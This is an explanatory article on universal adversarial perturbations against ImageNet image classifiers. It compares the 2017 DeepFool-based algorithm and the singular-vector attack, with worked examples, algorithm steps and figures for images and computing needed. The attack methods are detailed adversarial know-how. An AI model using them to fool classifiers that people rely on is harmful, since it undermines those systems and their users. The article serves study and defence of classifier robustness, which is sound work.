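# How many images and how much computing a universal adversarial perturbation needs

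## What a universal perturbation is and how its cost is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixels and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "labrador" or "digital clock". In 2013 two research groups independently published effective ways of computing small changes to an input that make a classifier output the wrong label, according to the US standards institute NIST's (2025) guide to attacks on machine learning. Those attacks compute a new change for every picture. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single faint pattern can change the label of most pictures it is added to. They named such a pattern a universal perturbation.

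Published methods for making a universal perturbation differ widely in how many images and how much computing time they need. Some use 10,000 photographs and some use none. Comparing them requires an exact definition of a universal perturbation and attention to what the papers measure.

### The definition

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to an image x, and treat x as a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. At a common input size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the list has 150,528 entries. The images come from some distribution μ, which here stands for natural photographs. For Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a vector v of the same length is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

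- ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
- P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

The perturbation bound ξ (xi) limits the size of v. The other condition sets the fraction of images whose label v must change, which is at least 80% when δ = 0.2. Many later papers write δ for the perturbation itself and ε for the bound, which makes their formulas easy to misread side by side. The definition doesn't require the smallest or the best v, and many vectors qualify. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five visibly different ones for the same network by shuffling the order of their images.

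Because nobody can compute a probability over all natural photographs, an attacker computes the perturbation from a sample, called the crafting images, and then estimates the probability on other images that were not used to compute it.

The subscript p specifies how the size of v is measured. The infinity norm is the largest single entry of v, ignoring its sign, so it caps the change at any one pixel. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it caps the total change, and a few pixels can change a lot if the rest change little. With pixel values running from 0 to 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed 10 in the infinity norm or 2,000 in the 2-norm. Their average test image measures about 250 in the infinity norm and 50,000 in the 2-norm, so each bound is roughly 4% of the image's size in that norm. The bounds are not interchangeable, because a pattern that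 shifts all 150,528 entries by 10 has a 2-norm of about 3,880, nearly double the 2-norm limit. Most later work uses the infinity norm with a bound of 10, which *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) lists as the most common choice and writes as 10/255, for pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### A cost the attacker pays once

Most attacks, whether per-image or universal, rely on gradients. A network's loss measures how far its output is from a given label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing this gradient takes one forward run and one backward run through the network, together called a gradient pass.

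A per-image attacker has to compute new gradients for every picture, which requires access to the network each time. A universal attacker does all the gradient passes beforehand, so perturbing a new picture takes only one addition and no access to the network. Suppose a per-image attack takes 20 gradient passes per picture, the number that Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) used in one of their tests in *Universal Adversarial Training*. At 10,000 pictures, that attack has used as many passes as a universal perturbation that took 200,000 to make, and applying the universal perturbation to each further picture takes almost no computing.

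In exchange, the attacker usually makes larger changes to each image. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a bound of 2 is often enough for per-image attacks to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably, while universal attacks have typically used 10. A fixed pattern also fails to fool the classifier on some images.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that the resources needed to make the pattern are negligible, because the attacker can reuse it without limit. This seems right for someone who already has the model and the images and wants to attack many pictures. Reuse doesn't help an attacker who cannot get the images. The argument also fails for defenders who train a network against universal perturbations, because they need new ones throughout training. Shafahi and colleagues say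 that earlier researchers judged such training infeasible for that reason.

Computing a gradient requires the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "black-box" for one with little or no knowledge, who may be able to submit images and read the answers. An attacker with the weights but not the training data would be "gray-box". Zhang and colleagues require only the architecture and the weights for a white-box attack. Their definition is better for measuring what an attack requires, because it treats access to images as a separate question. A black-box attacker can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate, another model whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers to the target.

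### ImageNet and the usual targets

Nearly all comparable numbers come from the ImageNet challenge set, a collection of photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they gathered the pictures from Flickr and image search engines and had people check the labels. Since 2012 the set has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Researchers usually take the crafting images for an attack from the training set and measure its success on the validation set. The common choice of 10,000 crafting images, ten per class, is 0.8% of the training set. A sample of 500 covers at most half of the classes.

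The classes are also fine-grained, with 120 dog breeds among them. A perturbation that changes the label from one terrier breed to another counts the same in scoring as one that changes it from a terrier to a flagpole.

Most of the attacked networks date from 2012 to 2015. AlexNet is the oldest and shallowest. VGG16 and VGG19 are plain stacks of 16 and 19 layers. GoogLeNet, or Inception-V1, runs filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet152 has 152 layers, with shortcuts that let signals skip some of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The figures below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

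| Network | Correct on clean images | Weights (millions) | Operations per forward run (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 61.1 | 0.71 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 138.4 | 15.47 |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 143.7 | 19.63 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 60.2 | 11.51 |

As the last column shows, one run through VGG16 takes about 22 times the arithmetic of one through AlexNet, so equal numbers of gradient passes can require very different amounts of computing. Researchers have been slow to drop these architectures. *Almost for Free* (2026), for example, has experiments on VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. This makes results easier to compare across years, but it also means that the computing needed to attack much larger models is mostly unmeasured.

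### Fooling rate and accuracy

The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation:

fooling rate = (number of test images with k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) / (number of test images)

Some papers call the fooling rate the "fooling ratio", and *Almost for Free* calls it the "attack success rate". Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, distinguish it from the targeted fooling rate, which is the share of images that the perturbation pushes into one class the attacker chose in advance. At a fooling rate of 80%, the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points on 50,000 validation images and about 0.6 on 5,000, the number used in *Almost for Free*.

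The true label appears nowhere in the formula. That is convenient for an attacker, who can measure success on unlabelled photographs. But it also means that the fooling rate counts changes, and a change is not always damage. The table above shows that GoogLeNet is wrong on about three images in ten before anyone attacks it. Take ten test images in that proportion and add a perturbation:

| Images | Before | After | Fooled? |
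|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | wrong | yes |
| 2 | right | right | no |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, with a different label | yes |
| 1 | wrong | right | yes |
| 1 | wrong | wrong, with the same label | no |

The attack changed seven labels out of ten, so the fooling rate was 70%. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points, from 70% to 30%. Of the seven changed labels, one went from wrong to a different wrong label, which left the network's user no worse off, and another went from wrong to right.

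Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy instead, because the fooling ratio also counts images that the perturbation corrects. They called the fooling ratio uncommon by then, but it may never have been uncommon, and Zhang and colleagues described it as widely used in 2025. The literature therefore uses both measures, and a reader cannot convert one into the other without the predictions for individual images. The fooling ratio is at least as large as the loss of accuracy, since at least that many labels must have changed. If the attack corrects no mistakes, the fooling ratio is at most the share of images that are misclassified afterwards.

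The gap between floor and ceiling can be wide. On Inception-V1, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues cut validation accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8%, a loss of 49.9 points. Its fooling rate could be anything from 49.9% to 80.2%, or higher if the perturbation corrected some mistakes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 78.9% for their 2017 attack on the same architecture. That attack was clearly the weaker of the two when both were measured by accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues ran it on the same 5,000 images as their own and for the same ten epochs, and it left accuracy at 40.7%. Comparing its 78.9% fooling rate with the 49.9-point accuracy loss would make it seem far stronger.

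Loss of accuracy is also a flawed measure, because it depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points and ResNet152 at most 78.3, whereas the fooling rate can reach 100% on both.

### Four costs

Making a universal perturbation requires a set of crafting images, gradient passes, running time and tuning. Papers nearly always state the number of crafting images. The kind of image also matters, because photographs from the target's own training set are harder to get than photographs in general.

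Gradient passes are the fairest unit of computing, because they do not depend on the machine. For a simple attack that takes one pass per image in each epoch, the count is the number of images times the number of epochs. Zhang and colleagues run 20 epochs with either 10,000 or 500 images:

- 10,000 images × 20 epochs = 200,000 gradient passes
- 500 images × 20 epochs = 10,000 gradient passes

They update the perturbation once per batch of 125 images, so the larger case gets 1,600 updates and the smaller gets 80. If an attack does worse with 500 images, the cause may therefore be too few images or too few updates, and a comparison at equal epochs can't show which. Shafahi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training longer on small samples. They ran 100 epochs on 500 images and 10 epochs on their largest samples, so 500 images and 5,000 images both took 50,000 passes.

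The simple count is also inaccurate when an attack does extra work inside each batch. Zhang and colleagues' method first adjusts a copy of the network's weights in ten steps, then adjusts the images in ten more, and then updates the perturbation. This takes about 21 passes per image instead of one, or 4.2 million for the run with 10,000 images.

Running time tells us how long an attacker must wait, but it means little unless we know the hardware. Zhang and colleagues list 27 minutes 58 seconds for a plain attack on VGG16 and 2 hours 21 minutes for their own, with about 20 gigabytes of memory in both cases, but do not name the graphics processor. Their attack used twenty-one times as many passes but took only about five times as long. Perhaps loading and preparing the images took up much of the plain attack's half hour, since that work does not grow with the number of inner steps. The gap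 between two attacks can be quite different in passes and in minutes, so it is worth having both measures.

Papers leave out the computing spent on tuning more often than any other part. Zhang and colleagues tried seven values for how far the weights may move and seven for how far the images may move, but their running times are for making a single perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed several perturbations for each network and continued with the best one. On VGG-19, the fooling rates they list for the different settings run from 33% to 60%, so an attacker who tried only one setting could have reached little more than half the best rate. An attacker who has the target's weights can try several settings and keep the best, but this isn't possible without either the weights or a way to submit test images, because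 the attacker can't measure fooling rates on the target.

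## The original attack: 10,000 images, pushed one at a time

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations with an algorithm that goes through the crafting images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that makes it work there. It finds that change with DeepFool, a per-image attack that three of the researchers had published earlier.

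### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. Suppose a classifier has only two labels and chooses between them by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is flat in this case. The shortest way to the boundary runs straight at it, along w:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool reaches it in steps. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

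With many classes, the network computes a score fₖ for each class k and outputs the class with the highest score. Write c for the image's original label. At every step DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class,

|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖₂

and jumps towards the nearest one. These jumps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm multiplies the total change by 1.02 to get across.

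DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. It is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, but the changes it finds are very small. On CaffeNet they averaged 0.27% of the image's 2-norm, compared with 3.5% for the fast gradient sign method, a common one-step attack.

### The loop over the images

The universal attack runs as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next crafting image x. If v already changes its label, skip it.
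3. Otherwise run DeepFool from x + v to find a small Δv that changes the label.
4. Replace v with v + Δv, then project it back to the perturbation bound.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on all the crafting images. If it is below the target, 1 − δ, go through the images again.

Projecting means moving to the nearest vector within the bound. For a bound of 10 in the infinity norm, the algorithm lowers every entry above 10 to 10 and raises every entry below −10 to −10. For a bound in the 2-norm, it shrinks the whole vector.

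A toy example shows how the pushes interact. Let each image have only two pixel values, so that v = (v₁, v₂), and let the bound be 3 in the infinity norm. There are three crafting images. The perturbation changes the label of

- image A if v₁ ≥ 2
- image B if v₂ ≥ 1
- image C if v₂ − v₁ ≥ 2

All three boundaries are straight lines, so the formula for r gives the exact smallest push. Leaving out the extra 2%, the first two passes go like this:

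| Pass | Image | v before | Push | v after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | B | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | C | (2, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| 2 | A | (0.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 0) | (2, 2.5) |
| 2 | B | (2, 2.5) | none needed | (2, 2.5) |
| 2 | C | (2, 2.5) | (−0.75, 0.75) | (1.25, 3), cut from (1.25, 3.25) |

After one pass v fools B and C, but the push for C has undone the push for A. Two images out of three is enough for the algorithm to stop if the target is 60%. With a target of 100% it continues, and in the second pass the projection cuts off part of the push for C, so v fools only B. From the third pass on, v ends every pass at (1.5, 3), and the loop never stops. No vector within the bound fools all three images, because fooling A requires v₁ to be at least 2, and fooling C as well would then require v₂ to be at least 4. With a looser bound of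 5, v would approach (2, 4), halving the remaining distance with each pass.

The order of the images matters too. Taking C, then A, then B gives (2, 1) after one pass, which fools A and B instead of B and C. In the full-scale attack, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled their images and got five perturbations for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

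### What the loop costs

With 10,000 crafting images, one pass can take up to 10,000 DeepFool calls. In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed a call at 510 milliseconds on CaffeNet and 800 on GoogLeNet, using a GTX 750 Ti graphics card. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient pass, needed 50 and 80 milliseconds, so a DeepFool call takes about as long as ten gradient passes. The method as described would need a gradient for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step, which should take far longer than ten passes, so the timed code presumably compared only a few likely classes.

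At ten gradient passes per call, going through the 10,000 images once takes the equivalent of up to 100,000 gradient passes, ten times as many as an attack that computes one gradient per image. With GoogLeNet on that card, this would take up to 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. Later rounds should take less computing, because v fools more of the images and the algorithm skips those.

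The calls also have to run in sequence, since each one starts from the v produced by the previous image. Graphics processors are fastest when they handle many images at once, but this algorithm processes them one at a time. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, attribute the attack's slow convergence to this design and add that DeepFool is one of the slower per-image attacks. Shafahi and colleagues later found that their own attack, which works on batches, was 13 times faster on average.

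They also point out that nothing guarantees that the outer loop converges. The toy example shows that it can fail to converge because one image's push undoes another's or because the projection undoes part of a push. The published perturbation for VGG-19 fooled the network on 77.8% of the images used to craft it, so a run aiming for 80% would have had to continue past that point, perhaps forever. An attacker can prevent an endless run by capping the number of passes.

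The smallest push for one image may also work poorly on the others. According to the survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, Dai and Shu modified the algorithm to choose a push in a similar direction to the previous one, even if it is not the smallest. This raised the fooling rate by 9% and made the attack converge faster.

The computing this algorithm needs also limits how a defender can use it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to harden VGG-F, a small, fast network, by training it for five more epochs on perturbed images. They drew from ten perturbations computed in advance rather than computing new ones as the network changed. A new perturbation then fooled the hardened network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%.

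### Results with 10,000 images

The main experiment used 10,000 crafting images and the full ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Crafting images, infinity norm 10 | Validation, infinity norm 10 | Validation, 2-norm 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
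| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. The largest gap under the infinity norm was 1.9 percentage points, on GoogLeNet. If 10,000 images had been too few, v would have overfitted them and done much worse on the validation set. So a larger sample would probably have helped little, and something other than sample size limited the fooling rate on the VGG networks to about 78%.

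The algorithm itself is the likely cause. The infinity-norm bound allows a larger total change than the 2-norm bound, yet v's fooling rate on VGG-16 was 12 percentage points lower under it. This comparison is not conclusive because the two bounds restrict v in different ways, but the survey lists two later attacks that fool VGG-16 on 94.3% and 97.4% of images, so better perturbations existed. Zhang and colleagues still included the 2017 attack in their 2025 comparison.

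The perturbations also partly worked on networks they were not made for, and they tended to push images into a few "dominant" labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. The researchers did not choose the dominant labels in advance. They suspect these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

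### Fewer images

The same researchers then recomputed the perturbation for GoogLeNet from smaller samples of 500 to 4,000 images. A perturbation computed from 500 images still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), around 2,000 images were enough to fool it on at least 50%. Reaching 78.9% took the full 10,000.

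This was surprising because one would expect a perturbation with 150,528 adjustable entries to overfit badly to 500 examples, and because 500 images can cover at most half of ImageNet's classes.

However, the 30% fooling rate does not prove that the perturbation worked on unseen classes. A random draw of 500 images would cover about 390 of the 1,000 classes, and a perturbation that fooled three-quarters of the images in those classes and none elsewhere would also fool about 30% overall. This is unlikely, because the perturbation pushes images towards a few dominant labels, and that effect doesn't depend much on an image's original class. Khrulkov and Oseledets later got high fooling rates from 64 images, which could cover at most 64 classes, too few to explain those rates.

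Waris Radji (2022), a student, repeated the experiment on a small scale in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*. Radji attacked VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16, with its last layer retrained for the 20 classes of the VOC2012 photograph collection. The attack used 1,000 crafting images, a bound of 2,000 in the 2-norm and a target fooling rate of 80%. It reached only 56%, presumably on the crafting images, and the perturbation fooled about 40% of the validation set. The crafting images came from that validation set and made up about a fifth of its roughly 5,000 images. If the 40% includes them, the rate on the remaining images was about 36%.

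The drop from 56% to 36% is a sign of overfitting. In the original experiment, with 10,000 images and the same 2-norm bound, the largest drop was 2.4 points, on VGG-19. Radji also blames the small sample for the low rate. The sample had 50 images per class, five times as many as in the original experiment, so the total number of images may matter more than the number per class. But this was one run on one network, and VOC2012's broader classes also lower the rate. It has a single class for dogs, so changing one breed to another doesn't count as a success.

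The reproduction does show that the algorithm works when someone else runs it. Random noise needed a 2-norm of 10,000, five times that of the computed perturbation, to fool the network on 40% of the validation set. The original perturbations for VGG-16 and VGG-19, computed on ImageNet, fooled Radji's network nearly as well as the one computed specifically for it. Radji suggests starting the algorithm from a ready-made perturbation like these instead of from zero, which could save some of the early passes.

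### Why a few images could be enough

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the geometry of the decision boundary to explain why small samples are enough. The smallest change that takes an image across the boundary is perpendicular to it, so DeepFool's output shows which way the boundary faces near that image. If the boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, no fixed pattern could do much better than random noise, which needs a 2-norm of roughly 20,000 to fool a typical ImageNet picture, compared with 2,000 for the universal perturbation.

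To test this, they computed the perpendicular directions for many validation images and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best account for a large set of vectors. Most of the perpendiculars lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. If that is right, an attacker needs only enough images to locate the subspace and doesn't have to learn about every class or kind of picture.

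They then drew a random vector of size 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 leading directions and added it to images not used to find those directions. This fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same size from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the actual attack on about 85%. The shared directions therefore account for part of the attack's effect but leave much of it unexplained.

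In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a bound on the size needed. If the boundaries are locally flat and all the perpendiculars to them lie in a subspace of m dimensions, some vector v of size at most √(e·m)/δ, measured in multiples of an image's distance to the boundary, fools the network on a share 1 − δ of images when either added or subtracted. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives about 260, while random noise needs about 390 and the actual universal perturbation only about 40. The flat-boundary model therefore predicts some advantage over noise, but a much smaller one than observed.

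Their explanation is curvature. Along certain directions, the boundary bends towards many images at once, so a small step crosses it for most of them. They located these directions for a small network using 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Random vectors drawn from these directions fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, about the same as the 2017 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. The method uses fewer images but more computing, because measuring curvature takes second derivatives. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 entries and an ImageNet picture has 150,528, so a full table of second derivatives would be about 2,400 times as large for ImageNet.

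## The singular-vector attack: 64 images and about a minute

Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack looks for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, the intermediate results computed between the pixels and the label. If the disturbance is large enough, it should grow through the remaining layers and change the label. The attack therefore doesn't need to find the decision boundary one image at a time, which is what the 2017 algorithm uses its computing for. A pattern computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the ImageNet validation set.

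### What the attack maximises

Write f(x) for the outputs of the chosen hidden layer on image x. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) v

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per hidden output and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that pixel value increases. The hidden layer therefore changes by roughly J(x) times v, and the attacker needs the v that J(x) stretches most.

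How much a matrix stretches a vector depends on how we measure the two lengths. For a matrix A, the (p,q)-singular vector is the v that solves

maximise ‖Av‖_q subject to ‖v‖ₚ = 1

The q-norm raises the absolute value of every entry to the power q, adds the results and takes the q-th root. With p = q = 2, the solution is the ordinary leading singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets set p = ∞, because the perturbation bound caps the change at each pixel, and q = 10 in their main experiments. A high q gives most of the weight to the hidden outputs that change most. The solution scales in proportion to the bound, so they compute v at size 1 and then multiply it by 10.

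Applied to a single image, this method gives a perturbation for that image only. To make it universal, they stack the Jacobians of all the crafting images into one tall matrix and compute its singular vector, which is the same as maximising the sum of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over those images. They assume, without proof, that a small batch gives nearly the same result as the whole collection.

The formula uses no labels or classifier output, so an attacker can work with unlabelled photographs. Once the layer is chosen, the attacker needs the network's weights only up to that layer.

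### The power method

To find the vector, Khrulkov and Oseledets use a generalised power method that the mathematician D. W. Boyd published in 1974. It starts from some v and repeats four steps:

1. Compute y = Av.
2. Replace each entry yᵢ with sign(yᵢ)·|yᵢ|^(q−1). Call the result u.
3. Compute w = Aᵀu, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.
4. Replace v with the signs of the entries of w.

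Step 4 is this simple only for p = ∞. For other values of p, the method raises the absolute values of the entries of w to the power p′ − 1, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, restores their signs, and divides the result by its p-norm. At p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so only the signs remain.

The vector w points in the same direction as the gradient of ‖Av‖_q^q with respect to v, so each iteration moves v as far as the bound allows in the direction given by the gradient. Since ‖Av‖_q^q is a convex function of v, the stretch never decreases. Every entry of the final v is +1 or −1 (barring exact zeros in w), so the perturbation shifts every pixel value by the full 10.

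For an example small enough to do by hand, let A have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), let q = 5, and start from v = (1, −1):

| Iteration | v | y = Av | u | w = Aᵀu | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (16, −1) | (47, 14) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (256, 81) | (849, 418) | (1, 1) |

The stretch ‖Av‖₅ rises from 2.01 to 4.17 in the first iteration. The second iteration leaves v unchanged, so the method stops at v = (1, 1), which is the best answer for this matrix.

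The method can also stop before it finds the best vector. If the rows are (2, −1) and (1, 3), the starting point (1, −1) maps to itself with a stretch of 3.08, although (1, 1) has a stretch of 4.00. An image with 150,528 entries has 2^150,528 sign patterns, too many to check. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, point out that computing (p,q)-singular vectors is NP-hard for most choices of p and q, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best vector. But the attack only needs a good one, and the power method usually seems to find one.

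### Avoiding a 30-terabyte matrix

The first pooling layer of VGG-19 has 802,816 outputs, so the stacked matrix for 64 images has about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns. Storing its 7.7 trillion entries at four bytes each would take roughly 30 terabytes.

The power method never looks at individual entries, however. It only needs the products Av and Aᵀu, and automatic differentiation, the routine that machine-learning libraries use to compute gradients, can supply both:

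- For Aᵀu, take the weighted sum of the hidden outputs, u·f(x), which is a single number. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is J(x)ᵀu.
- For Av, take the number (J(x)ᵀu)·v. It is linear in u, and its gradient with respect to u is J(x)v.

The second product requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes somewhat more computing than an ordinary gradient pass. The library computes both products image by image, adding up the results for Aᵀu and stacking those for Av. The longest vector then has 51 million entries and takes about 0.2 gigabytes, though the network's own intermediate results also take up memory.

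### Results with 64 images and with 16

Khrulkov and Oseledets used the same 64 images for every perturbation in their main experiment. The images apparently came from the 50,000-image validation set used for testing, but they make up only 0.13% of it, too few to affect the results. The best perturbations with an infinity norm of at most 10 fooled VGG-16 on 52% of images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet152, on 44%.

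These are the rates for the best layer of each network. For the two VGG networks, the researchers list four successive layers:

| Layer | Stretch, VGG-16 | Fooling rate, VGG-16 | Stretch, VGG-19 | Fooling rate, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
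| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest stretch gave the highest fooling rate, so the stretch, which the attack maximises, does not help in choosing the layer.

Using fewer images made little difference. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough for a fooling rate of 56%. Using larger batches or swapping in new images between iterations barely helped. In a separate test with q = 5, the fooling rate levelled off at about 63%.

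Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the attack damages the network's detection of edges, which could explain why 16 photographs are enough. A network's early layers apply the same edge detectors to every picture, so a pattern that disturbs them in 16 pictures should disturb them in most others. The perturbations look like dense patterns of edges, and they closely resemble the pictures that other researchers had computed to show which inputs activate an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet. Early layers also gave better perturbations than late ones, which fits this explanation.

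Gadetsky, Voronkova and two fellow students repeated the experiment at Skoltech, the institute where Khrulkov and Oseledets worked. In their slides, which share the paper's title, they report fooling rates of 56% on both VGG networks and 47% on ResNet50, using PyTorch's versions of the networks. The same layers gave the best results. The rates differ from the original ones by three or four percentage points, some higher and some lower, so the gap between VGG-16 and VGG-19 in the original paper may not mean much.

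### The one-minute estimate

For the second pooling layer of VGG-19, one iteration took about 0.06 seconds per image on an NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processor. The time grows in proportion to the number of images and the number of iterations:

0.06 seconds × 32 images × 30 iterations = 57.6 seconds

Khrulkov and Oseledets expect a fooling rate of about 60% from such a run. The one-minute figure is for 32 images, so 64 images would take almost two minutes. Elsewhere they give 60 iterations as an example of how few the method needs, and 64 images with 60 iterations would take nearly four minutes. These times leave out setting up the two product functions, which happens once per batch, but the run would still be short.

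The attack needs little computing partly because it uses only the first layers of the network. The second pooling layer comes after four of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, and these four account for about a quarter of the arithmetic in a forward run. If the two products together take about as much computing as three gradient passes through that part, the one-minute run takes the equivalent of roughly 700 full gradient passes. A first round of the 2017 attack through 10,000 images can take 100,000 passes.

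On the same hardware, the 2017 attack took about 10 minutes with 128 images and fooled VGG-19 on only about 20% of the validation set. With 64 images, it fooled the network on 14%, a number that Kamath and colleagues read from the paper's plot. This comparison is the best evidence for the singular-vector attack, because both methods were tested on the same network with a similar number of images, and the singular-vector attack made far better use of them.

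### The comparison with 3,000 images

The paper also makes the bolder claim that the 2017 attack would need about 3,000 images to reach a fooling rate of 60%. Khrulkov and Oseledets read that number off the curve in the 2017 paper rather than running the experiment. The curve is for GoogLeNet, whereas the singular-vector attack's 60% is for VGG-19.

The number of images the older attack needs varies with the network. *Fast-UAP* (2019), which proposes a quicker version, reports that the older attack needed about 6,500 images to reach 60% on ResNet-50, while the quicker version needed 2,500. On DenseNet-121, reaching 60% took the older attack about 5,100 seconds and the quicker version 1,500. So "several thousand" is a fair summary of how many images the older attack needs for 60%, but 3,000 isn't a measurement for VGG-19.

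The ResNet-50 results also show that it is misleading to treat the new attack as a replacement for thousands of images. The singular-vector attack reached 44% with its 64 images, and nothing suggests that more images would have raised that to the older attack's 60%.

### Choosing the layer and q

Kamath and colleagues concede that the singular-vector attack is stronger than their own, but object that its designers experimented extensively to find the best layer and the best values of p and q. The one-minute estimate does not include the time spent on those experiments.

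The objection slightly overstates what happened in the original experiments. Khrulkov and Oseledets kept p at infinity throughout and used q = 10 for their main results, although q ≈ 5 later turned out to be better on VGG-19. The objection is right about the layer, since the choice of layer alone made the difference between 33% and 60% on VGG-19.

VGG-19 has 21 convolutional and pooling layers. Trying six values of q on each would take 126 runs, or about two hours at a minute per run, and more in practice because later layers take longer. That is still little computing, but an attacker with only 64 images could not choose the layer and q well. Since the stretch doesn't show which layer is best, the attacker has to measure fooling rates, and on 64 images the sampling error is about six percentage points, too large to tell a 60% fooling rate from a 52% one. Separating those two with reasonable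 confidence takes something like 500 images.

An attacker can instead copy someone else's choice of layer and q. The students' results suggest that this works for the same architecture with different weights, but less well for other architectures. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, re-tuned the layer and q of the original attack for nine networks. Lower values of q worked better for most of them, nearly the opposite of the earlier result on VGG-19. Even with tuning and 256 crafting images, the fooling rates ranged from 13% on EfficientNet-B3 to 50% on ResNet101, so the 60% on VGG-19 looks like a favourable case.

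The attack did even worse in an independent test. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran many universal attacks on a standard ResNet50. The singular-vector attack was one of the weakest, lowering accuracy only from 76.1% to 64.3%, while the 2017 attack lowered it to 13.7%.

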